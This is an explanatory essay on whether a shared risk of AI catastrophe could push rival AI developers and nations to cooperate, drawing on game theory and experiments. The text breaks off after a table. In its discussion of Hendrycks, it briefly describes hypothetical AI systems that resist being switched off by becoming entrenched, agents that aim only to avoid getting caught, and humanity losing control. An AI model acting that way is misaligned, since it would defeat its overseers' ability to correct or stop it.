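# Can a Shared Catastrophic Risk Make Rival AI Developers and Nations Cooperate?

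## What is the call for cooperation, and what competition is it meant to reduce?

Some researchers now apply to artificial intelligence (AI) the old idea that a common danger ends rivalry. They argue that the most capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe for everyone, that competition makes this more likely, and that the rivals should therefore cooperate to remove the pressure to race. In this debate, catastrophic risk means a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or of humanity losing control of AI systems. The rivals are frontier developers (the companies and state bodies that build the most capable models of their time) and governments that want to stay ahead of other governments.

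President Ronald Reagan gave a well-known version of the idea in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 21 September 1987, when he wondered how quickly "our differences worldwide would vanish if we were facing an alien threat" from beyond the Earth. He then asked whether an alien force was not already among us, and named war and the threat of war (Reagan Library, 1987).

Invaders from space would threaten the rivals from outside, while war is something the rivals do to each other. A big enough war would harm all of them whoever began it, but each country has its own reasons for arming and adds to the danger when it does. An AI catastrophe would resemble war in this respect, because the people who would have to cooperate are the people building the systems. Reagan's dealings with the Soviet Union were more modest than his image of vanishing differences. Earlier in the same speech he reported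 an agreement in principle to eliminate a whole class of American and Soviet nuclear missiles. He expected the competition to continue, saying that the two countries would probably always have their differences, but he wanted to make it more stable.

### The argument from natural selection

Dan Hendrycks (2023) makes the most sweeping call for cooperation on AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, starts from three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions do not require DNA, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet them because developers build many different ones, base new models on old ones or on a competitor's, and drop the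 models that do badly.

Under these conditions, the traits that spread among AI systems may not be ones anyone wanted. Suppose a company can easily switch off one AI system, while another is so entangled with daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. The entangled system is more likely to be running next year. Or suppose one firm instructs its AI agents never to break the law, while a competitor instructs its agents only to avoid getting caught. The competitor's agents have more options and will tend to get better results. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help a system spread at people's expense, whether or not the system intends anything.

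Competition shifts control from people to machines in small steps that each look sensible, because firms and armies that hand more decisions to AI, with less checking, beat those that hold back. It also pushes out safety measures that reduce speed or performance. Hendrycks supports this with a short history of the field. Engineers could inspect the explicit rules by which IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Developers then moved to deep learning, in which a system learns from data and nobody writes the rules, and they discovered some abilities of their language models only after releasing them. He attributes this loss of control to competition to build the most impressive models. The history is accurate, but it is weak evidence for that cause, because a developer with no rivals would also have had good reason to adopt deep learning, which works better.

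He thinks selection among AI systems is assured, but policy could still affect its strength, which depends on how fast the systems adapt, how many varied ones there are, and how intense economic and international competition becomes. Cooperation would reduce that competition. Alongside more safety research and a refusal to grant AI systems rights for the next several decades, he therefore urges companies and nations to recognise the danger and cooperate to "extinguish competitive pressures", which is a very ambitious goal. Competitive pressure is the expected loss of market, money or security that discourages a developer or state from slowing down alone.

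Hendrycks thinks cooperation is possible because, in biology, "the threat of external dangers" can move individuals to drop their quarrels and work together. He gives no example of this there, and none of the examples from nature in his earlier chapter on cooperation shows rivals uniting. Vampire bats feed hungry members of their own group. Sterile worker ants serve the colony, and in filamentous bacteria roughly every tenth cell dies to provide nitrogen for the rest of the chain. A gazelle that sees a lion shrieks and warns the herd. The lion is an outside danger, but Hendrycks explains the warning by kinship, because the herd shares many of the caller's genes. Chimpanzees cooperate within the troop and attack other troops without mercy.

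Hendrycks had collected the examples to show that the mechanisms behind cooperation in nature would not make AI systems kind to humans. Another idea in the same work fits his call better. In what the anthropologist Christopher Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy, people who would each like to rule band together to stop the strongest from ruling them. Here the cooperators really are rivals, and the danger comes from among them. But Hendrycks uses the idea to propose a coalition of AI systems, with human help, that would restrain any system that sought power. He does not extend it to companies or states, and he notes that such a coalition fails once one member is stronger than all the rest combined. The common-enemy effect, a theoretical model in which a worse shared danger raises cooperation, is closer to what he needs. His examples are therefore weak support for his call, but the idea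 behind it may be sound.

### What each rival fears to lose

The disadvantages to companies of slowing down were familiar before the current race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, lists the expense of testing and research, the lost revenue from products a careful firm declines to build and, most importantly, the loss of the advantage of being first. The first firm can win customers who find it costly to switch later, and can secure scarce hardware, data and research talent. The ordinary incentives to make a safe product are weaker for AI, because customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

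Askell and colleagues also give the main reason to doubt this picture. Latecomers often do better than pioneers, since they can copy the leader's research and wait for the market and regulation to settle. If being first is worth little in AI, developers face little pressure to cut corners. Askell and colleagues say their analysis covers more pessimistic scenarios, in which the first-mover advantage is at least moderate.

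Some in the industry believed that speed mattered. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announcing in February 2023 that "a race starts today". It also quotes an internal email in which another Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Its examples from other industries include the Ford Pinto, which Ford designed and built in a hurry and whose petrol tank could explode in a rear collision, and Boeing's rush to match Airbus, which ended in two crashes and 346 deaths. Because these cases were chosen for having gone wrong, they don't show how often competition leads to disaster. The paper also describes disasters in which competition played little part, such as Chernobyl and the 1979 leak of anthrax from a Soviet military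 laboratory, so an AI industry without rivalry could still have a catastrophic accident.

States fear losing a war, which is worse than losing a market. In an example with invented figures, Hendrycks and colleagues describe military leaders who estimate that giving weapons more autonomy brings a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, and that holding back brings a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. If losing control meant human extinction and autonomy removed all danger of defeat, the gamble would look worthwhile to leaders who consider extinction less than about ten times as bad as defeat. Leaders who expect defeat to destroy their nation may well make that judgment. The calculation leaves out people in third countries, who would die too.

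### Two games

A lower risk of AI catastrophe is what economists call a public good, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped bring it about. A developer that slows down bears the whole loss of time and income, while everyone, including its competitors, shares in the safety. Enjoying such a benefit without contributing to it is called free riding.

The prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950, is a simple model of the problem. Each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. For example, two AI developers, A and B, can each slow down (cooperate) or race (defect). In each cell, A's payoff comes first, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

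| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A does better by racing in either case, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing.

In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side wants to cooperate if, and only if, it expects the other to do so. Suppose that racing, by either developer or by both, now carries a shared danger that costs each of them 2 points. Subtracting 2 from every cell in which anyone races gives this:

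| Assurance game | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| A races | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B slows, A now prefers to slow too, because its payoff is 3 rather than 2. If B races, A still prefers to race, because its payoff is 0 rather than −1. Both slowing and both racing are stable outcomes. With these payoffs, A should slow only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to slow. A shared danger can therefore make cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

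Repetition can also make cooperation possible, even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the developers meet round after round, and each will race forever once the other has raced. If A breaks the deal, it gains one point now (4 instead of 3) but loses one in every later round (2 instead of 3). A keeps the deal if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. The threat works only if A and B can see what the other is doing and there is a next round. Askell and colleagues think that AI development may be a race with no finish line, which would help sustain cooperation. But if one developer could gain a lead that nobody could ever close, there would be no later rounds in which to punish it.

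They list five things that make cooperation between companies more likely: high trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a firm that cooperates when others don't, small gains for a firm that defects when others cooperate, and large shared losses if everyone defects. Trust corresponds to A's estimate of what B will do, and the rest correspond to the payoffs in the tables. The call to unite against a common danger relies on the shared losses. Someone who doubted that fear of those losses would be enough could still work on the other four factors.

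### What the call takes for granted

The call depends on four claims, and any of them could fail while the others held.

1. The danger is real, and the rivals share it. Hendrycks describes his own story of AI systems slipping out of human control as speculative and far from certain. Whether the danger is shared depends on its kind. Losing control of AI would hurt every country, whereas a weapon that works as its owner intends hurts the enemy, and a government that worries mostly about such weapons will see the rival as the threat (Hendrycks himself later turned to deterrence between states).

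2. The rivals see the danger, and see it as shared. Some prominent people in the field do not regard the replacement of humans as a catastrophe in the first place. Hendrycks cites the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who accepts that humans will not remain "the crown of creation", and Google's co-founder Larry Page, who by one account considered digital life a desirable next step in evolution. Opinion in the industry has not stood still, though, and in 2026 heads of AI companies made their own appeals for a slower pace.

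3. Seeing the danger makes the rivals cooperate. The military leaders with their 10 and 99 per cent see it perfectly well and race anyway. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even, and the two superpowers had armed themselves into that position while dreading such a war.

4. Cooperation reduces competition and does not merely move it elsewhere. Hendrycks's chimpanzees are a warning on this point, since a troop that works well together is all the more dangerous to its neighbours. If the AI companies of one country pooled their research in order to outrun another country, they would feel less pressure from one another, while the two governments might feel more.

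## Why would a shared danger make rivals cooperate?

The call for cooperation assumes that rivals who see a common danger will act together against it. The simplest reason they might is that defending the group serves each rival's own interests, which biologists call by-product mutualism. An animal that drives a predator off a shared territory to save its own food and shelter also makes its neighbour safer. *The evolution of cooperation*, a 2004 review, distinguishes by-product mutualism from cooperation with relatives and from cooperation with partners who give something in return.

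By-product mutualism suits rivals, who are rarely kin and often distrust each other. But it lasts only while defending against the danger benefits the defender. The common-enemy hypothesis holds that a worse danger makes defending beneficial more often.

### From Kropotkin to game theory

In *Mutual Aid*, the Russian anarchist and naturalist Peter Kropotkin (1902) described his travels as a young man through Siberia and northern Manchuria, where snowstorms and frosts killed animals in enormous numbers. He looked eagerly for the bitter struggle within each species that most Darwinists expected, but did not find it. Instead he saw tens of thousands of deer gather from a huge area to cross the Amur river ahead of the deep snow. He also cited horses that form a ring against wolves. He concluded that the main struggle was against nature, and that animals that helped each other did better in it.

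Kropotkin was a forerunner of the common-enemy hypothesis, but he did not hold the modern version. He attributed horses forming a ring against wolves to an instinct of solidarity, not to each horse's self-interest. His observations don't show cooperation rising as conditions got worse, and he thought periods of real scarcity left the survivors too weak for any progress to follow. He also accepted that readers might think he portrayed animals too favourably, and said he was correcting a literature full of pitiless struggle.

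In the twentieth century the sociologists Georg Simmel and Lewis Coser argued that an outside enemy makes a group more cohesive, and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz used a common enemy to explain alliances between states. The economists De Jaegher and Hoyer point out in *Cooperation and the common enemy effect* (2012) that in most such accounts the enemy changes people's feelings or preferences. They wanted to know whether a common enemy would make people cooperate more even if they stayed just as selfish.

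Michael Mesterton-Gibbons and Lee Dugatkin sketched an answer for animals in 1992. They compared what an animal gains by cooperating when its partner also cooperates with what it gains by cooperating alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, both gains are negative. As the environment gets harsher, the gain from cooperating with a partner turns positive first, which produces an assurance game. In still harsher conditions, the gain from cooperating alone also turns positive, and everyone cooperates. In their account, a worse danger never reduces cooperation.

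### The two effects in one example

Kris De Jaegher and Britta Hoyer later found that it can. Suppose two neighbours share a territory whose survival is worth 10 to each of them, and a neighbour who defends it gives up 2. If nobody defends, they lose it. Under a mild threat, one defender saves the territory half the time and two save it nine times in ten. If both defend, each gets 9 − 2 = 7 on average. If only one defends, that one gets 5 − 2 = 3 and the other gets 5.

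| Mild threat | B defends | B stays home |
|---|---|---|
| A defends | 7, 7 | 3, 5 |
| A stays home | 5, 3 | 0, 0 |

A gets more by defending whether B defends (7 against 5) or not (3 against 0), so both defend. Suppose the threat then becomes harsh, and one defender succeeds only one time in ten, while two still succeed nine times in ten.

| Harsh threat | B defends | B stays home |
|---|---|---|
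| A defends | 7, 7 | −1, 1 |
| A stays home | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B defends, A now loses 6 by staying at home, up from 2. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016), in *By-product mutualism and the ambiguous effects of harsher environments*, call this the boomerang effect, because defection hurts the defector. On its own, it leads to the common-enemy effect, in which more danger brings more cooperation. But if B stays at home, A used to gain 3 by defending and now loses 1. This is the sucker effect. The worse the danger, the less a lone defender can achieve, and the weaker the incentive to defend alone.

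Which effect is stronger depends on how likely A thinks B is to defend. If A puts that probability at *p*, defending raises the expected value of A's territory by 8*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 7*p*. That exceeds the 2 that A gives up to defend only when *p* is above 1 in 7. The harsher threat has therefore made cooperation less secure, because each neighbour used to defend whatever it expected the other to do.

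The damage is small in this case, because a neighbour who thought the other equally likely to defend or not would still defend. Biologists and economists often measure such effects with evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population when those with higher payoffs leave more offspring. A common convention treats every starting mix of cooperators and defectors as equally likely. Under it, the chance that the neighbours end up cooperating falls from 100 per cent to 6 in 7, or about 86 per cent.

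If the cost of defending rises from 2 to 6, the result reverses. Under the mild threat, a lone defender adds 5 to the value of the territory and a second adds 4. Neither gain covers the cost, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Under the harsh threat, a second defender adds 8, so joint defence becomes stable, but only if each neighbour thinks the other is more than 5 in 7 likely to defend. The chance of cooperation rises from zero to 2 in 7, or about 29 per cent. This is a common-enemy effect, but two strangers who each think the other is as likely to defend as not would still not defend.

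### When more danger raises cooperation and when it lowers it

In the first of De Jaegher and Hoyer's 2016 models, the effect of a shared danger depends on the cost of contributing. Two players can produce a public good that is worth *V* to each if both contribute. The model treats danger as a rise in complementarity, the degree to which one player's effort is useless without the other's. Complementarity is written *k* and runs from ½ to 1. A single contributor produces (1 − *k*)*V*, and the second adds the remaining *kV*. If contributing costs less than (1 − *k*)*V*, each player contributes whatever the other does. If it costs more than *kV*, neither contributes. In between, they play an assurance game, in which each does best to contribute only if the other does.

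As danger raises *k*, the range in between widens to include low-cost efforts that were previously certain and high-cost efforts that were previously hopeless. More danger lowers cooperation when the cost is below half of *V* and raises it when the cost is above that.

In their second model, danger is the number of random attacks on a shared territory with two sides, one for each player. Suppose that losing either side means losing everything, which is again worth 10 to each player. With one attack, each defender adds 5 to each player's expected payoff, whether or not the other defends. With two attacks, a lone defender adds only 2.5 and a second adds 7.5. With three, they add 1.25 and 8.75. As before, more danger makes defending alone less valuable and joining another defender more valuable, and the cost of defending remains important.

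If the sides can survive separately, and each is worth 5 to both players, the sucker effect disappears. A single attack can hit only one of the two sides, so an undefended side has an even chance of being spared, and defending it adds only 2.5 to a player's expected payoff. With two attacks an undefended side is more likely to be hit, and defending adds 3.75. Neither figure depends on what the other player does. If defending costs 3, the game with one attack is a prisoner's dilemma in which neither player defends, but with two attacks both defend, without needing to trust each other.

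So the effect of a greater danger depends on which kind of danger AI poses. If one developer's care removes part of the risk, a greater risk gives each developer more reason to be careful. If a single reckless developer could cause the catastrophe alone, the careful ones achieve little until all are careful, and a greater danger makes their choices depend more on what they expect the others to do.

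For larger groups, *Harsh environments and the evolution of multi-player cooperation* (De Jaegher, 2017) again finds that a worse danger has opposite effects on cooperation when the cost of cooperating is low and when it is high. But at intermediate costs, cooperation first rises with danger and then falls.

When a public good needs a minimum number of contributors, a higher minimum can sometimes make cooperation easier to sustain. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* (De Jaegher, 2020) shows that this happens because a contribution matters only when the group would otherwise be one short. Suppose groups have seven members and contributing costs 35 per cent of the benefit. If four contributors are enough, the chance that exactly three of the other six contribute is never higher than about 31 per cent, so contributing is never worth its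 cost and cooperation dies out. The same happens if three or five are enough. If all seven are needed and the other six contribute, the last contribution always determines whether the group succeeds. Full cooperation can then last, although it takes hold only in a population where about 84 per cent already cooperate.

### Threats that choose their targets

In a 2012 paper, De Jaegher and Hoyer compared natural threats such as snow, which strike regardless of who is defended, with human or animal enemies, which can look for the weakest defender. Suppose two defenders share a resource that one successful attack destroys. The resource is worth $10 to each of them, and defending costs each $6. If nature strikes one of them at random, defending raises the chance that the resource survives by 50 percentage points, whatever the other does. That is worth only $5 to the defender, so neither defends.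 An intelligent attacker strikes whoever is undefended, and so in effect punishes defectors on the group's behalf. The resource then survives only if both defend, and joint defence becomes stable if each thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to take part.

When the cost of defence is low, the comparison reverses. At a cost of 2, each side would defend against nature whatever the other did, but would defend against an intelligent attacker only if it expected the other to defend too. De Jaegher and Hoyer give the example of neighbouring houses where a fire in one spreads to the others. If nobody else has an alarm, a cheap one is still worth buying against accidental fires, but not against an arsonist, who will set fire to the house next door instead.

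Against a random threat, free riding also becomes more tempting as the group grows, because each of *n* defenders protects only 1/*n* of the resource. With five defenders, defending isn't worthwhile if it costs more than 2. Against an intelligent attacker, joint defence stays stable in a group of any size, as long as each defender expects all the others to defend.

An accident at one AI company that affected everybody would be closer to the random threat, for which De Jaegher and Hoyer give the example of an accident at a nuclear plant. A thief or hostile AI system that sought out the laboratory with the worst security would be closer to the arsonist, and only in that case would a laboratory reliably suffer for its own carelessness.

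An enemy that understood this would try not to unite its victims. In the same model, an attacker facing expensive defence does better if it can commit to striking at random. De Jaegher and Hoyer compare this to a competition authority investigating a price cartel. If it audits the firms that hide their tracks badly, each firm has a reason to be careful, but if it audits at random, each firm is tempted to leave the precautions to others. In *Collective action and the common enemy effect* (2016), they find that an intelligent attacker makes a difference only if the defenders commit first and visibly and the attacker cannot commit to striking at random.

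In *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies* (De Jaegher, 2017), the attacker decides how many attacks to make. Danger then encourages cooperation (the common-enemy effect) only where complementarity is lowest, and it still discourages cooperation where complementarity is high and defence takes little effort. Threats that adapt are therefore a weaker basis for cooperation than the older literature suggested. In *Network disruption and the common-enemy effect* (Hoyer and De Jaegher, 2023), an enemy that attacks the connections between players can induce them to build an efficient network or cause the whole network to fall apart.

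People who warn of a danger have incentives too. Suppose the defenders in the expensive case cannot tell whether they face nature or an enemy. They can sustain joint defence as long as they think the chance of an enemy is above 20 per cent, so a government that cares about them does best not to reveal that the threat is only natural. De Jaegher and Hoyer offer this as an explanation of why governments look for scapegoats abroad. It also gives rivals some reason to be suspicious of how anyone who wants them to cooperate describes the danger.

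### Players of unequal strength

In all these games the players have the same amount at stake. When their stakes differ, a worse threat can end the defence altogether. Suppose the territory in the first example is worth 18 to a strong player and 2 to a weak one, and defending it costs either player 2. Under the mild threat, the strong player defends alone because doing so brings it a benefit of 9. The weak player stays at home because joining in would bring it only 0.8. Under the harsher threat, defending alone would bring the strong player only 1.8, and joining in would bring the weak player only 1.6, so neither defends.

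When the cost of defence is cut to 1.5, the harsh threat has the opposite effect. The strong player still finds it worthwhile to defend alone, and the weak player, who used to free ride, now joins in. Among very unequal players, then, more danger helps cooperation when the cost of defence is low and hurts it when the cost is high, which is the opposite of the rule for equals.

In the harsh case, the strong player could bring the weak player into the defence by giving it anything over 0.4, and joint defence is worth far more than that to the strong player. De Jaegher and Hoyer describe a model by the economists Dan Kovenock and Brian Roberson in which a common enemy leads a richer player to give some of its resources to a poorer one, leaving both better off. A leading AI developer or state might likewise share technology or money, if it were willing to strengthen a rival.

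### What the example leaves out

The most important omission is a prize for defecting. The neighbour who stays at home avoids the burden of defence but does not take the other's land. A developer that races while its competitor slows down may win the competitor's customers, and a state may win a military lead. If, under the harsh threat, a player who stays at home while the other defends also wins a prize worth more than 6, staying at home beats defending whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. If the winner could enjoy the prize only when the territory survived, which happens one time in ten, the prize would have to be worth more than 60. The results of AI race models depend on whether the prize survives a catastrophe.

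A danger will not unite people who believe they can do nothing about it. The example leaves this out because it also assumes that two defenders do as well against a harsh threat as against a mild one. Suppose instead that two defenders succeed only one time in four, while a lone defender still succeeds one time in ten. Each then gets 0.5 from joint defence but 1 from staying at home while the other defends, so cooperation collapses even at the low cost of 2. In the simulations of *Binary birth-death dynamics and the expansion of cooperation* (2014), players on a grid die out if their earnings from their neighbours fall below a set minimum, and cooperation does best when that minimum is neither very low nor very high.

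Defence in the example protects everyone, including those who do nothing. De Jaegher (2019), in *Harsh environments*, considers club goods, from which contributors can exclude others, and finds that a worse danger then consistently lowers cooperation. With the numbers above, if a neighbour who stays at home gets nothing, defending alongside the other is worth 7 more than staying at home under either threat, so the boomerang effect does not grow. Defending alone is worth 3 under the mild threat and −1 under the harsh one, so only the sucker effect remains. Where the benefit goes only to those who did not contribute (De Jaegher calls this a charity good), a worse danger consistently raises cooperation. Lower catastrophic risk from AI is a public good, not a club good or a charity good, so the theory allows a worse danger to either raise or lower cooperation.

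### When the danger recedes

By-product mutualism creates no lasting obligation, so in theory it usually ends when the danger that made it worthwhile has passed. Suppose the neighbours whose defence costs 6 have learned to defend together under the harsh threat, and the threat then eases, so that a lone defender's chance of success rises from one in ten towards one in two. At first both keep defending, because each still expects the other to. Once a lone defender would succeed more than three times in ten, a second one adds less than 6, so each neighbour does better to stay at home even if it is sure the other will defend.

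Something similar happens in yeast. *Friends become foes when environments become 'benign'* (Hays, 2016) describes work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Harvard on two strains that each make an amino acid useful to the other. The strains cooperated until conditions became easier, then competed.

Neighbours who each give up only 2 to defend are an exception. For them, a receding danger removes the sucker effect, and each goes back to defending without needing to trust the other. Repeated dealings can also keep cooperation going after the danger that started it has gone.

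All of this treats the danger as independent of what the rivals do. When rivals cause the danger by competing, successful cooperation reduces the danger that gave them a reason to cooperate. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026) models a game in which the players' behaviour, the risk and the cost of cooperating all affect one another. The state in which everyone defects and both the risk and the cost of cooperating are at their maximum is stable, so extreme danger alone does not push the players out of it. Some versions of the model have one or two other stable states, and where a group starts determines which one it ends up in.

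## What do experiments show about cooperation under threat?

In theory, a worse danger can raise or lower cooperation. Researchers have studied its actual effect through experiments in laboratories, at a summer camp and in a city with a long sectarian conflict. Many of these experiments test whether members of a group help each other more when another group threatens them. Fewer test whether rivals help each other against a danger to them all, which is what cooperation on AI would require.

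### Cooperation inside a group that faces another group

The psychologist Gary Bornstein devised the Intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma to study groups in conflict. Players in two groups of three choose between keeping money and contributing it. A contribution helps the player's own group, as in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but it also takes money from the other group. In a 1994 experiment by Bornstein and Ben-Yossef, players contributed 54.7 per cent of the time in this game and 27.2 per cent of the time when a single group played alone. Conflict between the groups doubled cooperation within them, but that cooperation came at the other group's expense. When both groups contribute equally, the gains and losses cancel out and the players lose the money they contributed.

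In *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation*, Weisel and Zultan (2021) argue that the effect of group conflict on cooperation depends on whether people think the threat is aimed at their group or at themselves. The usual instructions describe a contest between the totals of two groups. Weisel and Zultan rewrote them to describe each opponent's contribution as lowering the player's own earnings, but kept the sums of money the same. Under the new wording, conflict cut cooperation from 61 to 31 per cent. Under the usual wording, it raised cooperation slightly overall, and from 33 to 55 per cent among players with a cooperative disposition. In another version, players divided ten tokens between a private account and the conflict. They gave 48 per cent of their tokens to the conflict when the wording presented the threat as aimed at their group, and 38 per cent when it presented the threat as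 aimed at them individually.

They explain some evidence from outside the laboratory in the same way. Americans rallied behind President George W. Bush after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but people with personal ties to the victims were less likely to support him. Firms gave more to local charity after small disasters and less after major ones. These correlations have other possible explanations, such as the damage a major disaster does to a firm's finances.

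Laboratory groups also have no history. Silva and Mace (2014), in *Cooperation and conflict*, instead studied Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, Northern Ireland, where violence since the 1960s had killed more than 3,000 people. They surveyed 940 residents about sectarian attacks and threats and paid them £5 each. They then gave 466 of them the chance to donate the money to a recipient picked at random from a Catholic school, a Protestant school and the charity Save the Children. None of the residents knew that the offer was an experiment. Silva and Mace also dropped 832 stamped letters on pavements, addressed to invented Catholic, Protestant and cancer charities, and counted how many arrived.

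People under more threat were less likely to help the other community. After adjusting for income, education and other traits, the least threatened people had a 64 per cent chance of giving to the other community's school, compared with 20 per cent for the most threatened. Letters addressed to the other community's charity had a 70 per cent chance of being returned from the least threatened neighbourhoods, compared with 30 per cent from the most threatened. Threat had no detectable effect on what people did for their own community, for which wealth was a better predictor.

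People who already dislike the other community may also feel more threatened by it, so the survey could not show that threat was the cause. Better evidence comes from Belfast, where Protestant protests turned into riots after the council voted in December 2012 to fly the Union flag over City Hall on only 18 days a year. Silva and Mace (2015), in *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, compared 49 donation decisions in two neighbourhoods before the riots with 77 during them and 102 afterwards. The average gift fell by £1.03 during the riots. Gifts to people's own schools fell by £1.23 and rose by £1.04 afterwards. The samples are small, the £1.23 fall is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and the researchers did not follow the same people over time. Even so, there is no sign that the riots made either community more generous to its own.

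Silva and Mace suggest that a more united community gains little in a dispute over flags, schools and housing, whereas in laboratory games the more united group always wins. Another possible explanation, based on Weisel and Zultan's argument, is that people whose own streets were unsafe felt threatened as individuals. Either way, a government that presents a foreign rival as the threat may lose cooperation abroad without gaining any at home.

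### Rivals with a task in common

The best-known experiment on cooperation between rivals took place in 1954 at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues brought 22 boys, aged about 11, to a summer camp in two groups and kept the groups apart for the first week. The boys named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. Sherif's team then set the groups against each other in a tournament with prizes, and the groups burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. Shared meals and film shows did not end the hostility, and the boys threw food during the meals.

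Sherif then gave them problems that neither group could solve alone. The camp's water supply failed, and all the boys had to search for the fault. They could hire a film only by pooling their money. When a truck that was to fetch food would not start, both groups pulled it with a rope. Hostility returned after the first of these tasks but faded as the tasks continued. The share of the Rattlers' choices of friends who were Eagles rose from about 6 per cent at the end of the tournament to about 36 per cent at the end of the camp. The Eagles' choices of Rattlers rose from about 8 to 23 per cent.

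At an earlier camp, in 1949, Sherif gave rival groups a common enemy by having them play together against an outside team. This eased their hostility for a time. He did not repeat it at Robbers Cave because he thought uniting some groups against others eventually led to larger conflicts.

The Robbers Cave result is weaker than its fame suggests. Sherif studied a single pair of groups and had no comparison camp in which the boys simply spent another week together. Gina Perry's *The Lost Boys* (2018), based on archives and interviews, reports that the camp's staff encouraged the hostility. It also describes a camp that Sherif abandoned in 1953, where the boys had made friends before he divided them. The staff secretly damaged the boys' belongings to start a feud, but the boys worked out that the adults were to blame and stayed friends.

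The result is also difficult to apply to AI because the tournament was over before the shared tasks began, so the boys gave up nothing by helping each other. AI developers would have to cooperate while still competing.

### A danger to competitors, and who exaggerates it

Barclay and Benard (2013), in *Who Cries Wolf, and When?*, studied people who faced a common danger while competing with each other. In each round, one of three players received 80 laboratory dollars and the other two received 50. Players could put any part of their money into a common fund, which the experimenters increased by half and shared equally. Each round also carried a random chance, from zero to 100 per cent, that the group would fail and everyone would lose the earnings from that round and the one before. Each dollar in the fund lowered that chance by half a percentage point. If the player with 80 dollars kept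 less money than the other two combined, one of those two took over the position, and each was more likely to win it the more they had kept. Contributing to the fund therefore weakened a player's position in the contest, much as a developer that spends on safety has less to spend on speed.

Danger increased cooperation. In the first of three studies, with 66 people, each extra percentage point of danger led players to contribute another 0.31 per cent of their money. The second study, with 96 people, found that competition reduced cooperation. It compared the contest with a version in which the privileged place changed hands at random. Players contributed 38 per cent of their money when they competed and 50 per cent when the place changed hands at random, and groups failed in 24 per cent and 15 per cent of rounds respectively. Barclay and Benard estimate that the danger would have had to rise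 by about 36 percentage points to offset the effect of the contest.

Players saw an announced level of danger instead of the true one, and any of them could anonymously raise or lower it by five points for each dollar spent. Nearly everyone who paid to change it raised it, and players in the privileged position did so most. In the first study, they spent 2.5 per cent of their money on raising it, against 0.9 per cent for the others. On average they spent two dollars and raised the announced danger by ten points, which led the other two players to contribute about 3.10 dollars more between them. Exaggerators got back only 1.55 dollars of that through the fund, but they also benefited from a lower chance of failure and from challengers having less money to use against them.

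Barclay and Benard think players did not exaggerate the threat to save the group, because those who exaggerated most tended to contribute least, and because holders of the privileged position exaggerated more when they could lose it to a competitor than when chance decided who held it. A third study, with 108 people, also let the privileged player divide the fund. These players took 57 per cent of it after contributing 37 per cent, and they still exaggerated more than the others. All the players responded to the threat figure even though they knew that anyone could alter it. Some critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating danger in this way. The experiments show that a leader can have a motive to do so, but not that any particular warning is false.

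### A rival firm or a bad economy

Barclay and Benard (2020), in *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation*, used the same game to compare threats from other people with threats from nature or circumstance. They had 120 people in 40 groups play as co-owners of a business. Half read that the business could go bankrupt in an uncertain economy, and half read that rival firms could outcompete it. No rival firms existed in the game, the odds and payoffs were identical, and fewer than 6 per cent of the words in the instructions differed. Players who read about rival firms contributed more, by about 7 per cent of their money.

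The gap in cooperation between threats from rival firms and threats from the economy was widest when the danger was low and disappeared when it was very high, though this narrowing fell just short of statistical significance. Barclay and Benard explain it by saying that "dead is dead", meaning that the source of a threat no longer matters when failure is nearly certain. They offer a similar explanation for an experiment by Jordan and colleagues, in which groups had to reach a known target to earn a bonus. Whether the target came from a competing group made no difference. In Barclay and Benard's own experiment, players in the privileged position also spent more than the others on exaggerating the threat from rival firms, but not on exaggerating the threat from the economy.

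An AI accident is more like the bad economy, and a foreign country's AI programme is more like the rival firm. This result suggests that warnings about the foreign country will move people more than warnings about an accident, unless they think an accident is very likely.

### Paying to avoid a catastrophe

In Barclay and Benard's game, the fund made the group richer as well as safer. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues removed that benefit in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), so that the players' only financial reason to pay was to avoid a loss. Each student in a group of six had €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they all risked losing it, with a probability announced at the start. Ten groups played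 at each level of risk.

| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Expected money per player if all pay €2 a round | Expected money per player if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

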